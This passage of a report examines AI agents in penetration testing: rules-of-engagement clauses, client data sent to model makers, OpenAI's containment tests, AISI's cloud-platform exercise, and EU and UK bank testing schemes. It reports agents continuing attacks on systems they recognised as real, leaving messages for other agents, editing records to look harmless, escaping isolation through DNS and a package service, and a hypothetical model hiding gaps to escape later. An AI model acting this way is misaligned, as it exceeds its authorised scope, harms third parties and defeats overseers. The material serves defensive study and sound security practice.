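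An agent's instructions can contain wrong information. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. An agent testing a client's systems could make a similar mistake if the client has sold a subsidiary that still uses the client's name, or given up a cloud address that now belongs to another customer.

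An agent may also carry on after noticing the problem. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Newer models may be better at this, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber also suggest, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

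The limits therefore need to hold even when the model is mistaken. The testing firm can run the agent on a machine whose only outside connection is through a gateway. The harness runs each command the model proposes, and the gateway checks the destination of any resulting traffic against a list of approved addresses. It blocks traffic to any other address and alerts a person. The agent has no account on the gateway, so it cannot edit the list.

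A draft standard takes the same approach. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released its Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard in April. Its 173 requirements cover eight areas, and the first few concern validating the rules of engagement and checking address ranges and domain names. According to Astra, which sells penetration tests, the platform must enforce the scope while the agent is running and enforce safety limits outside the model. The standard is at version 0.1.0 and OWASP classes it as an incubator project, so clients can borrow from it, but it is not yet settled practice.

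Somebody has to watch an agent while it works, because filters on outgoing traffic cannot always keep it within its scope. Filters can block traffic by address, but they cannot detect whether a message sent through the client's own mail server will deceive a supplier's staff. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is therefore too optimistic in recommending them as a way to make it "impossible" for an agent to leave its scope. After AISI's disclosure, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough" either (Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

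### Rules of engagement, clause by clause

Sinha and colleagues value formal rules of engagement because they make testers and clients accountable to each other. An agent cannot be accountable to anyone, so the agreement has to assign every duty to a person or a firm.

| Clause | Usual rule for human testers | Change for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of systems, read with common sense | Exact addresses, domains and accounts that a gateway can enforce; everything else is out of scope |
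| Forbidden actions | No disruption and no use of customers' data | Also no contact with outsiders, no new accounts on outside services, no published code and no changes to its own monitoring |
| Credentials | Testers may use those they find | Separate, short-lived accounts for the agent; credentials it finds work only on listed systems, and the client replaces them afterwards |
| Rate of activity | Testers' judgement | Limits on requests per second, on machines probed at once and on the number of sub-agents |
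| Human approval | Client approves exceptional steps | Three lists: actions the agent may take alone, those a named tester must approve and those the client must approve |
| Stop conditions | Either side telephones the other | Either side can halt every agent within seconds; the harness also halts them if monitoring fails |
| Logs | Testers' notes and the output of their tools | Every prompt, command, result and approval, with times, stored where the agent cannot alter them |
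| Clean-up | Testers remove their tools | The harness lists each change as the agent makes it, and testers also search outside services for leftovers |
| Liability | Contract and insurance cover testers' mistakes | Contract and insurance explicitly cover the agent's autonomous actions and harm to third parties |

A short scope clause might be:

> The testing firm may direct the agent only at the addresses, domains and accounts in Schedule A, during the hours stated there. All other systems are out of scope, even those that carry the client's name or that a listed system can reach. The firm shall enforce Schedule A with a network control that the agent cannot change. If it is unclear who owns a system, the firm shall suspend work on it until the client confirms ownership in writing and adds it to Schedule A.

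The list of forbidden actions has to include things that no client would think to forbid a human professional. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed them. Red teams sometimes need to deceive a client's staff, and AI can now imitate a colleague's voice or face. According to Pogorelec, such imitation needs its own justification and authorisation, with safeguards proportionate to the harm it might do to the people it targets.

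A limit on the rate of activity does little to hinder a patient red team, since one request per second still allows 86,400 a day. But the limit might make it impossible to simulate the 25-minute ransomware attack described earlier, so a client that wants to test its response to a fast attack will have to relax the limit on agreed machines during agreed hours.

For emergencies, OWASP's *Implementation Guide* proposes stopping an agent in two phases. Within 5 seconds, the platform blocks new actions but lets requests already under way finish, which reduces the risk of leaving a system half changed. Within 60 seconds, it forces anything still running to end. AISI took up to an hour after the first alert to end its runs and isolate the machines. An agent sending ten requests a second would send 36,000 in an hour, compared with 50 in 5 seconds.

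Logs matter more than usual because an agent can change the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, notes that AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Investigators normally rely on such records to establish what happened. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Jungco recommends tamper-resistant logs that also record any change of identity.

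Clean-up can involve other companies. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what its agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted. In a client's test, anything an agent leaves behind could also spoil the results, since a later agent might find an account left by an earlier one and report an attack path that the test had created.

Liability is the hardest contract clause for a small firm. A client can authorize attacks only on its own systems, so if an agent strays onto someone else's, the owner could bring a claim against the firm. OpenAI's contract for cyber access makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials and requires it to notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects a use outside the approved purposes. A testing firm could therefore have to tell OpenAI about an accident on a client's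 network, so its agreement with the client should allow that notice and limit what it contains.

### What the model maker learns about the client

An agent can act only on information that its harness sends to the model, such as a list of machines produced by a command. If the model is closed, that information goes to computers run by the model's maker or a cloud company. Many harnesses resend earlier results with each new step, so a password that the agent finds in the first hour may leave the client's network hundreds of times. By the end of a successful attack, the operator of the model has received roughly the same data that a thief would want.

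| Material sent | Why the model needs it | How far redaction helps |
|---|---|---|
| Network maps | To choose the next machine | Partly: false names and addresses hide identities but not the structure |
| Credentials | To log in | Largely: the model sees a placeholder, and the harness inserts the real password |
| Source code | To look for flaws | Little: the model has to read the code it is analysing |
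| Unpatched flaws | To plan the attack | Hardly at all: the model often works out the flaw itself |

This material may be visible to the model maker's staff, the cloud company that hosts the model, their subcontractors and the vendor of any testing platform in between. Offensive security work resembles the misuse that model makers look for, so a red team's prompts are more likely than most to reach a human reviewer. Anyone who breaks into one of these companies could read whatever it has stored.

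In CREST's survey, 92 per cent of providers (24 firms, if all 26 answered) said that sending client information to an external or cloud-hosted AI service requires the client's explicit approval. According to Yam News, 85 per cent expect future contracts to include requirements for AI, and 81 per cent expect clients to ask within a year how testers use it.

A client needs to know how its data will be handled for its approval to mean much. Pogorelec lists where the data is processed and stored, how long it is kept, whether it is used for training, which subcontractors are involved and who has access. Some firms already put promises in writing. Packetlabs, as Kucinic explains, promises in its statements of work to keep client data away from "public AI services" and out of model training. A client should still ask what "public" covers, because a business account with a model maker isn't open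 to the public but does send data to an outside company.

A data clause could settle such questions in advance:

> The testing firm may send client data to an AI model only if Schedule B names the model, its operator, the place of processing and the retention period. The firm shall ensure that no recipient trains a model on the data. It shall remove passwords, keys and personal data before sending anything to an outside operator, and shall never send the material in Schedule C. It shall report any breach of this clause within 24 hours. After the final report, it shall hand the logs to the client and delete its own copies.

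Limiting retention shortens how long the data is at risk. Zero retention leaves nothing for an intruder to steal later, though the model maker's computers still process every prompt. Model makers are reluctant to grant zero retention for offensive work because it leaves them less evidence of misuse. Anthropic's exemption covers only internal use, so a client may have to choose between hiring an outside firm that uses Anthropic's strongest model and getting a promise that Anthropic stores nothing.

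Redaction works well for passwords but has to be almost perfect. Suppose an agent encounters 300 credentials and a redaction filter has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. The filter will miss three on average, and the chance that it catches them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The client should therefore replace every credential the agent encountered, even if the filter seems to have worked.

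Running a model locally avoids the need for an outside operator. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it first sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company. Carrying out an attack may require a more capable model than this forensic work did.

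It also needs to be clear whose computers a "local" model runs on. If it runs on the testing firm's computers, the firm still holds the client's network maps and lists of unfixed flaws, possibly alongside those of its other clients. A client with enough computing power can instead host the model and give the testers access, so the data never leaves its premises.

### When the model maker is a competitor

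The risk is greatest for AI developers, because the strongest models for testing come from their rivals. If a developer whose own model is mediocre at hacking hires a firm that uses Claude or GPT, and the agent finds a way to the developer's model weights, Anthropic or OpenAI may have received a map of the developer's research cluster, parts of its training code and a description of an attack path that is still open. The contract may forbid the supplier to read or keep any of this, but the developer cannot easily check that the supplier complies.

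A developer can reduce the exposure by changing models partway through the test. The testers might use a competitor's model on the office network and on internet-facing machines, which hold fewer secrets, then switch to an open-weight model or the developer's own at the boundary of the research cluster. If the second model is weaker, a longer run or a leg-up can partly make up for it. The report should state where the switch happened, since the testers' failure to break in beyond that point is weaker evidence of security.

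The testers can also withhold file contents from the model. To show that an attacker could steal training code, an agent only has to show that it can open the file, not read the algorithms inside. The harness can open the file locally and return to the model only the file's size and confirmation that the attempt succeeded. This applies the idea of the dummy weights file to algorithmic insights. It doesn't work when the agent has to read the code to carry out the attack, for example to exploit a flaw in a training script. For those files, the developer has to choose between a local model and human testers.

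### How human approval distorts the result

The most obvious safeguard against a stray agent is to require the client's approval. CREST's survey asked providers which uses of AI most clearly need the client's explicit approval, and 62 per cent picked autonomous testing actions. The other 38 per cent may still think those actions need approval.

A person can't approve every action a capable agent takes. Reviewing each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log for one minute would have taken about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. A tester who has to approve that many actions is also likely to stop reading them. The only practical approach is to approve whole classes of action and decide individually on steps that could cause damage or go outside the agreed systems.

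Even a few approvals can change the test's results, because each one slows the simulated attack. Pogorelec reports that such delays can affect the assessment of how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack. Suppose an agent needs three hours of working time between setting off the first alarm and reaching its goal. If the rules require 12 approvals on the way and each takes 20 minutes, the attack lasts seven hours. The client's staff need six hours to respond, so they stop the agent an hour before it would have reached its goal, and the testers report a successful response. A real attacker using the same agent without approvals would have finished three hours before the staff acted.

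Let *T* be the agent's working time after the first alarm, *n* the number of approvals, *w* the average wait for each and *D* the time the defenders need. The test wrongly shows a successful defence if

*T* < *D* < *T* + *nw*.

In the example, this happens whenever the defenders need between three and seven hours. The testers can narrow the range by requesting fewer approvals or answering requests faster. If the client approves routine steps in advance and only three decisions remain, the attack takes four hours, and the test correctly shows that a six-hour response is too slow. If a tester on duty answers each request within two minutes, the attack takes 3.4 hours with all 12 approvals, but the firm has to keep someone on duty for as long as the agent runs.

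Some waiting is realistic, because attackers supervise their agents too. For example, a red team imitating the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign should keep pauses of a few minutes and treat only the waiting beyond that as unrealistic.

CREST recommends that testers document such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. The simplest way to do this is to log the time of each request and answer, then report the attack's duration with and without the waits. Subtracting the waits gives only an approximation because the pauses also affect the chance of detection. They give analysts more time to examine each alarm, but they also spread the alarms out, and a burst might have attracted attention sooner.

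Replaying an attack gives a cleaner measurement. Once the agent has found a path, the client can approve its exact steps, and the agent can repeat them at full speed before anyone fixes the weaknesses or tells the defenders about the test. The agent is also less likely to stray because it no longer has to search. If the defenders caught the first attempt, they may recognise the second sooner, so the replay should take place on a different shift or start from a different machine.

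## How do AI developers test their own defences?

Unlike a testing firm's other clients, an AI developer may have a stronger model than any its testers can buy. OpenAI has begun using its own models to attack its systems, and has described this work in enough detail to serve as the main example here. Much less is publicly known about who tests the defences of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, how often, and with which AI.

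*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published general safety frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. It therefore matters how precisely a framework describes the company's security tests.

### Tests of a model and tests of a company

"Red-teaming" in a developer's documents can mean several kinds of work, and a company can do a lot of one kind without doing any of the others.

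| Kind of test | Simulated attacker | Target | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard test | A user who wants forbidden help | The model's refusals and the filters around it | Whether a user can get that help |
| Containment test | The model itself | The isolated environment where the model runs | Whether the model can reach the internet or other systems |
| Test of the company's defences | An outsider or a dishonest employee | Staff, buildings, networks and storage | Whether somebody could steal or sabotage a model |

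OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access for one safeguard test. AISI received prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of OpenAI's models with some guardrails removed, so that it could look for weaknesses in the protection against biological misuse. The test did not assess whether a thief could copy the models' weights.

Containment tests come closer to testing the company's defences, because a gap that lets a model send out messages may also let a thief send out data. But a boundary that contains a model inside the research cluster may not stop an engineer with legitimate access to the storage from stealing data.

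OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both models and company security. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's frontier AI law and to serve as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models, expert red-teaming helps OpenAI judge whether a model has become dangerous enough for a higher risk tier. For security, the framework lists red-teaming, penetration testing and vulnerability scanning among OpenAI's internal and external checks. It also lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, in which outside auditors examine a company's controls and procedures without having to attack its systems.

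The framework does not specify which class of attacker the security testers imitate, how often they test or which AI tools they use. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI tested itself against something like RAND's OC2 or OC4. The fuller version behind the public summary may include these details.

OpenAI is more careful about tests of its models, treating a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound because better harnesses and methods may later get more out of the same model. The same reasoning applies to a failed red-team attack on OpenAI's network, since a better-equipped team might have got further.

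### Who attacks OpenAI

| Announced | Tester | Target | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | SpecterOps, continuously | Corporate, cloud and production environments | None mentioned |
| August 2026 | Automated tests, then in development | Boundaries of the research environments | OpenAI's own models |
| 2 November 2026 | Cathedral, with OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's defences in general | OpenAI's own models |
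| 6 November 2026 | Hacktron | Connections to outside services | Models open to Daybreak Red users |
| 18 November 2026 | Teams of AI models, continuously | Isolation of the research environment | OpenAI's strongest models |

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes realistic simulated attacks by SpecterOps, the security company that later helped AISI build its Zero Energy range. By then, OpenAI already had outsiders attacking its production systems as well as its office network. At the same time, it raised its top reward for reporting a flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) reports another increase in November 2026. Rewards attract many people with different tools, including whatever AI they can get. But OpenAI pays for individual flaws, so the reports reveal little about whether its staff would notice an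 intruder who combined several.

The Cathedral project is a security sprint, a short period of concentrated work. Cathedral's researchers use OpenAI's models and work alongside OpenAI's own teams. OpenAI hopes they will bring different expertise and ways of finding weaknesses. Hacktron, which has a narrower task, examines whether OpenAI's systems stay secure when they interact with external services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Its testers have access to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for penetration testing, for this work.

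Connections to outside services are worth testing separately, because they create paths through a boundary that otherwise looks closed. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to import software packages. An attacker with a supplier's stolen token could use a similar path to get in.

Both projects also avoid the confidentiality problem that other developers face when testers use a competitor's model, because OpenAI already owns everything the agent finds. OpenAI can therefore let the agent read unredacted source code.

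These are still announcements by companies that benefit from being seen to test their defences. Once it has fixed the flaws, OpenAI could make the results more useful to outsiders by publishing the class of attacker, the access the testers started with, the model and its budget, and whether the testers reached their goal. It could do this without describing the attack path.

### Models that test their own containment

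In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company sets out how it protects models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. The isolation has three layers:

- a sandbox that limits what the model's programs may do;
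- virtual machines that separate this work from the underlying computers;
- network and cloud boundaries that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

OpenAI has several of its strongest models work together to attack these layers, trying to reach the internet or break through a boundary. These tests follow an August commitment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where OpenAI wrote that it was investing in automation to test its boundaries continuously against simulated attacks.

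Using several models at once is sensible. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the package service as a message board, according to 日本時事新聞. A test with a single agent could not have found that weakness.

Such tests have to catch gaps like the one a research agent found on 20 September. While working on a training task that involved search, the agent discovered that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It is unclear whether the continuous tests were already running. If they were, they missed this gap.

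OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after the review began. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If this alert belonged in that category, the response took about five times as long as the rules allow.

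OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have helped little in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Work now also stops automatically when internet access is detected, which is the more relevant change. A containment test should therefore measure both whether an agent escapes and how long it keeps operating afterwards.

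A model that tests the environment confining it would have a reason to report only some of the gaps it finds if it wanted to get out later. OpenAI can check for this by planting flaws and counting how many the model reports. A model that randomly concealed one flaw in five would have only about a 1 per cent chance of reporting all of 20 planted flaws (0.8²⁰). The check is weaker against a model that can tell planted flaws from real ones and conceals only the real ones. Human testers or a model from a different developer would provide a more independent check, though using another developer's model brings back the confidentiality problem.

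Containment tests also start with the agent already running inside the research environment, much as in an assumed breach, so they don't test defences against deceptive messages, stolen laptops or bribed employees. OpenAI needs SpecterOps or a similar firm to test those.

### AISI's attack on its own research platform

The most detailed public account of AI agents attacking an AI research environment is *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, by AISI, a government body. It describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the cloud platform where AISI's researchers work. A staging copy is a separate version for trying things out before they go live. This one had no real data or users, but its defences and detection systems matched those of the live platform.

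The simulated attacker began with the access of an ordinary researcher, who can type commands on a developer's virtual machine. Its goals were to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three approaches, each taking people longer to set up than the last.

| Approach | How it worked | What it found | Where people spent their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's code | The most reports rated "high" or "critical", many of them exaggerated or not exploitable | Checking the reports |
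| Autonomous attack | An agent tried to reach forbidden information in the staging copy | A hidden attack path to other users' data | Building the test with AISI's evaluation software |
| Attack directed by a person | A security researcher guided an agent and approved every action | The same underlying misconfiguration | Directing the agent and following leads by hand |

The attack path had five independent steps and required no action from the victim. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model with strong hacking skills found it for less than £150 in usage fees. The whole project cost less than £1,000.

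The approach that was easiest to start took the most staff time. Some of the flaws it reported were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest. Only the most experienced engineers, whom a developer can least spare, could tell which flaws were real. An agent that attacks a running system does much of this sorting itself, because it reports only the attacks that work.

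The security researcher approved each action in the exercise and still uncovered the misconfiguration, so close human supervision need not stop a team from finding an attack path. Such supervision would have distorted a test of how fast staff respond, but AISI was not running one.

A basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take over credentials and unexpected network traffic. This result is encouraging for companies with good monitoring, although AISI describes the detected behaviour as aggressive, and a more patient agent might have been harder to detect.

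At £150, this attack is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's OC1 amateur, but an OC1 attacker starts with no access. A better comparison is the insider in OC3, or an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account. Before capable agents existed, a disgruntled researcher with no hacking background would have struggled to assemble the five unintuitive steps, but that person may now need only an agent and £150. A developer with hundreds of researchers therefore has reason to count more of them as capable insiders.

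The low price also makes the test easy to repeat. AISI has to build the autonomous test only once and can then rerun it with each new model, as it plans to do. Even at £1,000 a month, a year of runs would cost £12,000 in model usage, much less than the labour for one ten-week red-team exercise. Engineers would still have to check and fix what the agents found.

### A specification for top-tier red teams

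Companies can mean very different things by "red-team exercise". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes written specifications for the most demanding tests of AI systems and the infrastructure around them. The tests would be "adversary-calibrated", meaning matched to a particular class of attacker.

The proposal came out of interviews with senior experts and a workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Specifications for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. They did not make the top ten for importance alone, where a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first. The specifications thus ranked high for cost-effectiveness because the experts considered them relatively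 easy to carry out and neglected.

One argument for a specification is that no commercial service fully simulates an OC5 attacker. This is plausible given the difference in labour. An OC5 operation's thousand people, working 160 hours a month each, put in 1.92 million hours a year, which is 1,200 times as many as a four-person team puts in over ten weeks. AI cannot close that gap because the state would have it too, so a specification at this level has to rely on giving the red team leg-ups.

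The specification would also have to cover AI. If it fixed the number of testers, their experience, the length of the test and the starting access, but not the AI tools, a team that ran an older agent once and a team that ran it ten times with a larger budget would both comply. A specification that named a model would be out of date within months. A general rule would last longer. For example, it could require testers to use the strongest model that the attacker class could plausibly get on the day the test starts, and to spend at least 1 per cent of that attacker's budget on running it.

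A specification could make commercial tests more consistent, but Gekker and colleagues also see a role for governments. State red teams can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, so their assessments may be better than commercial ones. The researchers suggest that continuous testing may be more useful than occasional tests, and point to the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A resident red team could assess how a new model changes an AI developer's exposure without waiting for the next annual test.

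Another suggestion is purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders share what they learn as they go. Defenders can adjust their detection immediately, so a company may fix more problems in the same time. But staff who know about the attack cannot show how they would behave on a normal day, so purple-teaming cannot replace a secret exercise.

The paper also calls for research on whether the assessments find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents. The second question looks urgent, because if human teams with different agents disagree as much as the two products in Doyensec's comparison did, a single pass will mean little even under a good specification.

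Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and two of the three own shares in the company. The paper's disclosure statement lists the red-teaming specifications among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop, so they had some influence over the ranking process. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured the authors' interests.

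That review makes it less likely that the proposal ranks highly only because it would be good for business. The conflict of interest would matter more when somebody writes the specification. A testing firm could set requirements that it already meets and its competitors do not, while developers might push for requirements that are easy to satisfy. A public body with its own technical staff would be a better choice to write it, with both groups as advisers.

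### Should testers get an unreleased model?

A developer with a finished but unreleased model has to decide whether to let its red team use it. The best argument for allowing this is that attackers already inside the company might use the model too. At OpenAI, employees start using a new model in their daily work before its public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. An intruder who takes over an employee's account might get both the model and this access. OpenAI applies its public filters against cyber misuse at this stage and monitors every use. These measures would hinder the intruder, but a red team cannot find out how much without using the model.

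Lending testers the model before release also gives the developer more time to fix what they find. If open-weight models match a new model 4 to 7 months after its release, as AISI estimated, a developer that tests with it two months before release has 6 to 9 months to make repairs before anyone can download an equivalent. That is two months more than if the testers had waited for the public version.

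If a developer's unreleased model is as far ahead of its released model as GPT-6.2 Astra was of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, testers using the released model may run out of time before they find attack paths that a state with a model as good as the unreleased one would find.

However, a model with reduced safeguards is dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents in the July incident attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, and that they got past the existing controls. A red team needs its agent to reach real office systems and outside services, so it cannot use the strict isolation that OpenAI now requires for research.

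Somebody could also steal the testers' access. Let *q* be the chance that the stronger model finds an attack path that would otherwise have led to a theft of the weights, and *V* the loss from that theft. Let *r* be the chance that lending the model leads to a leak, and *v* the loss from the leak. Looking only at theft and leaks, lending is worthwhile if

*qV* > *rv*.

If the developer gives testers a copy of the weights, a leak is a theft of the weights, so *v* equals *V* and lending is worthwhile only if *r* is smaller than *q*. If the developer keeps the weights and lets testers send requests to the model, a thief gets only access that the developer can shut off, so *v* is much smaller. With *q* at 2 per cent and *v* at a tenth of *V*, lending would be worthwhile at any leak risk below 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate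 why the form of access matters more than the decision to lend.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testers use models already available to approved firms | Adds no new risk to the unreleased model | May miss what the strongest attackers could find |
| Developer's staff run the unreleased model on the testers' instructions | Few people gain access | Slower, and staff learn the testers' plans |
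| Testers use the model on the developer's own machines | Testers can follow their own leads, and the weights stay in place | More people need vetting and supervision |
| Testers use the model remotely | Easiest for the testing firm | An attacker could take over a tester's computer |

Keeping the test secret is difficult in all three arrangements that use the unreleased model. Under OpenAI's August rules, a serious monitoring alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If a red team's agent triggered one, it would warn the people whose unprepared response the test is meant to measure. Instead, a small group that knows about the exercise would have to monitor the model, with the power to stop it, while the ordinary security staff rely on what they see in the network.

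The developer's model may also have been trained on the company's code or internal documents, which could help it recognise systems that an outsider's model would have to explore. Testers can record this advantage as a leg-up. It makes a failed attack stronger evidence that the defences work, but a successful one may overstate what an outsider could do.

The third arrangement in the table seems the best compromise for a developer that stores very valuable weights. Testers could begin with the models that approved firms already use, so that other companies can compare the result with their own. They could then use the unreleased model on the parts of the network where they got stuck, working on the developer's machines and under separate supervision. If only the stronger model finds a path, the developer learns what to repair before the release. If the developer's own model is poor at hacking,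 its testers will have to apply to use another developer's.

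## How are regulated testing schemes adding AI-enabled attackers?

AI developers choose who attacks their systems and which attacker those testers imitate. Large banks in the European Union, by contrast, are told when to hold a test by a public authority, which also approves the description of the attacker before the test begins. The rules allow that attacker to use AI but do not yet require it. In 2026, European and British authorities began to consider including AI-enabled attackers in tests.

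### From notification to attestation

TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) is a framework that national authorities may adopt, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the current version. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the digital security of financial firms, requires the most important firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details. It copies TIBER-EU's method, so firms can use the framework as a handbook for complying with the law.

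By default, the regulation covers systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm whose risk does not justify a test and add others, such as a crypto-asset company. Firms are normally tested every three years. The ECB cites cost and staffing as the reasons for not testing more often, but DORA lets an authority ask for a different frequency.

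| Stage | Who does most of the work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank's control team | Up to 6 months | Agreed scope, hired testers |
| Threat intelligence | An outside intelligence provider | 4 to 6 weeks | A report with at least three scenarios |
| Test plan | Testers | 2 to 3 weeks | Attack paths, schedule, permitted techniques |
| Active testing | Testers | At least 12 weeks | Objectives reached or missed |
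| Joint review | Testers and defenders | Up to 10 weeks | Two reports and a replay of the attack |
| Closing | The bank | Up to 8 weeks | Summary and repair plan, then an attestation |

The control team is the small group at the bank that knows about the test. It chooses the critical functions to include, such as payments, and sets "flags", the objectives the testers try to reach. It also hires an intelligence provider and a red team. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow the test from start to finish.

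The intelligence provider studies what an attacker could learn about the bank and which attackers have the motive and ability to attack it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider usually proposes at least six scenarios. The head of the control team picks three or more, after hearing from the testers and the authority's test manager. The scenarios in the final report must include service interruption, data corruption and theft of confidential information. The authority then approves the report.

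The testers turn the chosen scenarios into a plan for getting in, moving through the systems and reaching the flags. They attack the live systems for at least twelve weeks and report to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. The regulation allows the control team to give them a leg-up, in the form of information or access, when they cannot continue alone and have no reasonable alternative, including when they lack time or resources. The bank should not hand over a flag directly or switch off a security control.

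After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers describe what they did, and the defenders match each step with what they saw and how they responded. The two sides then replay the attack together and work on anything the test could not cover. The test has no pass or fail result, but the bank submits a repair plan with the root cause of each weakness, and the authority attests that the test met the rules.

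A bank that ran the attack for the minimum twelve weeks and used all the time allowed for the other stages would need about 65 weeks, or 15 months, not counting the authority's reviews.

Britain's CBEST follows a similar order of scoping, threat intelligence, attack and closing review. The regulators choose the firms and take part throughout. STAR-FS, a second British scheme, uses much the same method but leaves more of the management to the firm, so regulators can include more firms without supervising each one as closely. Both schemes use suppliers accredited by CREST. Neither is based on a regulation as detailed as the EU's, so British authorities should find it easier to change what a scenario contains.

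### Where AI fits into the rules

The obvious place to add AI is the intelligence report's description of likely attackers. The report must cover technological trends and assess each likely attacker's capability and intent. The provider also explains why it left out other kinds of attacker, and AI undermines some of the usual reasons. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that AI substantially lowers the threshold for treating someone as a qualified threat to a financial institution. A provider that dismissed a small criminal group in 2024 for lack of skill should therefore reassess that group.

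Listing the attacker's techniques is less likely to bring AI into the test. The ECB wants providers to use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and its sample table has columns for the attacker, the flag, the tactic, the technique and the procedure. An attack run by AI agents could produce the same entries as one run by people. For example, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 stood out as dangerous because an agent chained the stages together, but a provider could fill in the ECB's columns accurately without recording that. The table needs at least two more columns, for tools and speed.

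The rules neither require nor forbid AI among the testers' tools. The European Commission regulates the testers' experience, references, insurance and conduct, so a team can comply whether it runs dozens of agents or works entirely by hand. The bank and the authority can approve an agent and set its limits in the test plan, which lists permitted and forbidden techniques.

Some existing duties restrict how testers use a hosted model. Testers have to securely store the data they collect, dispose of it when the test ends and delete the passwords and keys they obtained. They may not attack systems outside the scope or disclose results without authorisation. A team whose model maker keeps prompts for its own purposes would have trouble proving that it had deleted everything. The regulation also calls for "scope and date kill switches", which stop testing tools from working outside the agreed systems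 or after the agreed date. The European Commission wrote that requirement with malware in mind, but it suits AI agents well.

The test plan's schedule should account for attack speed. The whole active phase must last at least twelve weeks, but testers can run a single scenario in an afternoon. A fast attack is likely to be noisy, and staff who notice it may stay on alert for weeks. The ECB advises banks to consider noise when they order the scenarios, so the fastest one should normally come last. Weekly progress meetings are also far too infrequent to supervise an agent that takes a step every few seconds.

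### A documented intrusion as a scenario

Suppose a European bank keeps customers' records in a cloud system. Its intelligence provider chooses suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters as the attackers to imitate, one of whom went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The entry below follows the ECB's format but adds the attackers' tools, their pace and the basis for each assumption.

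| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
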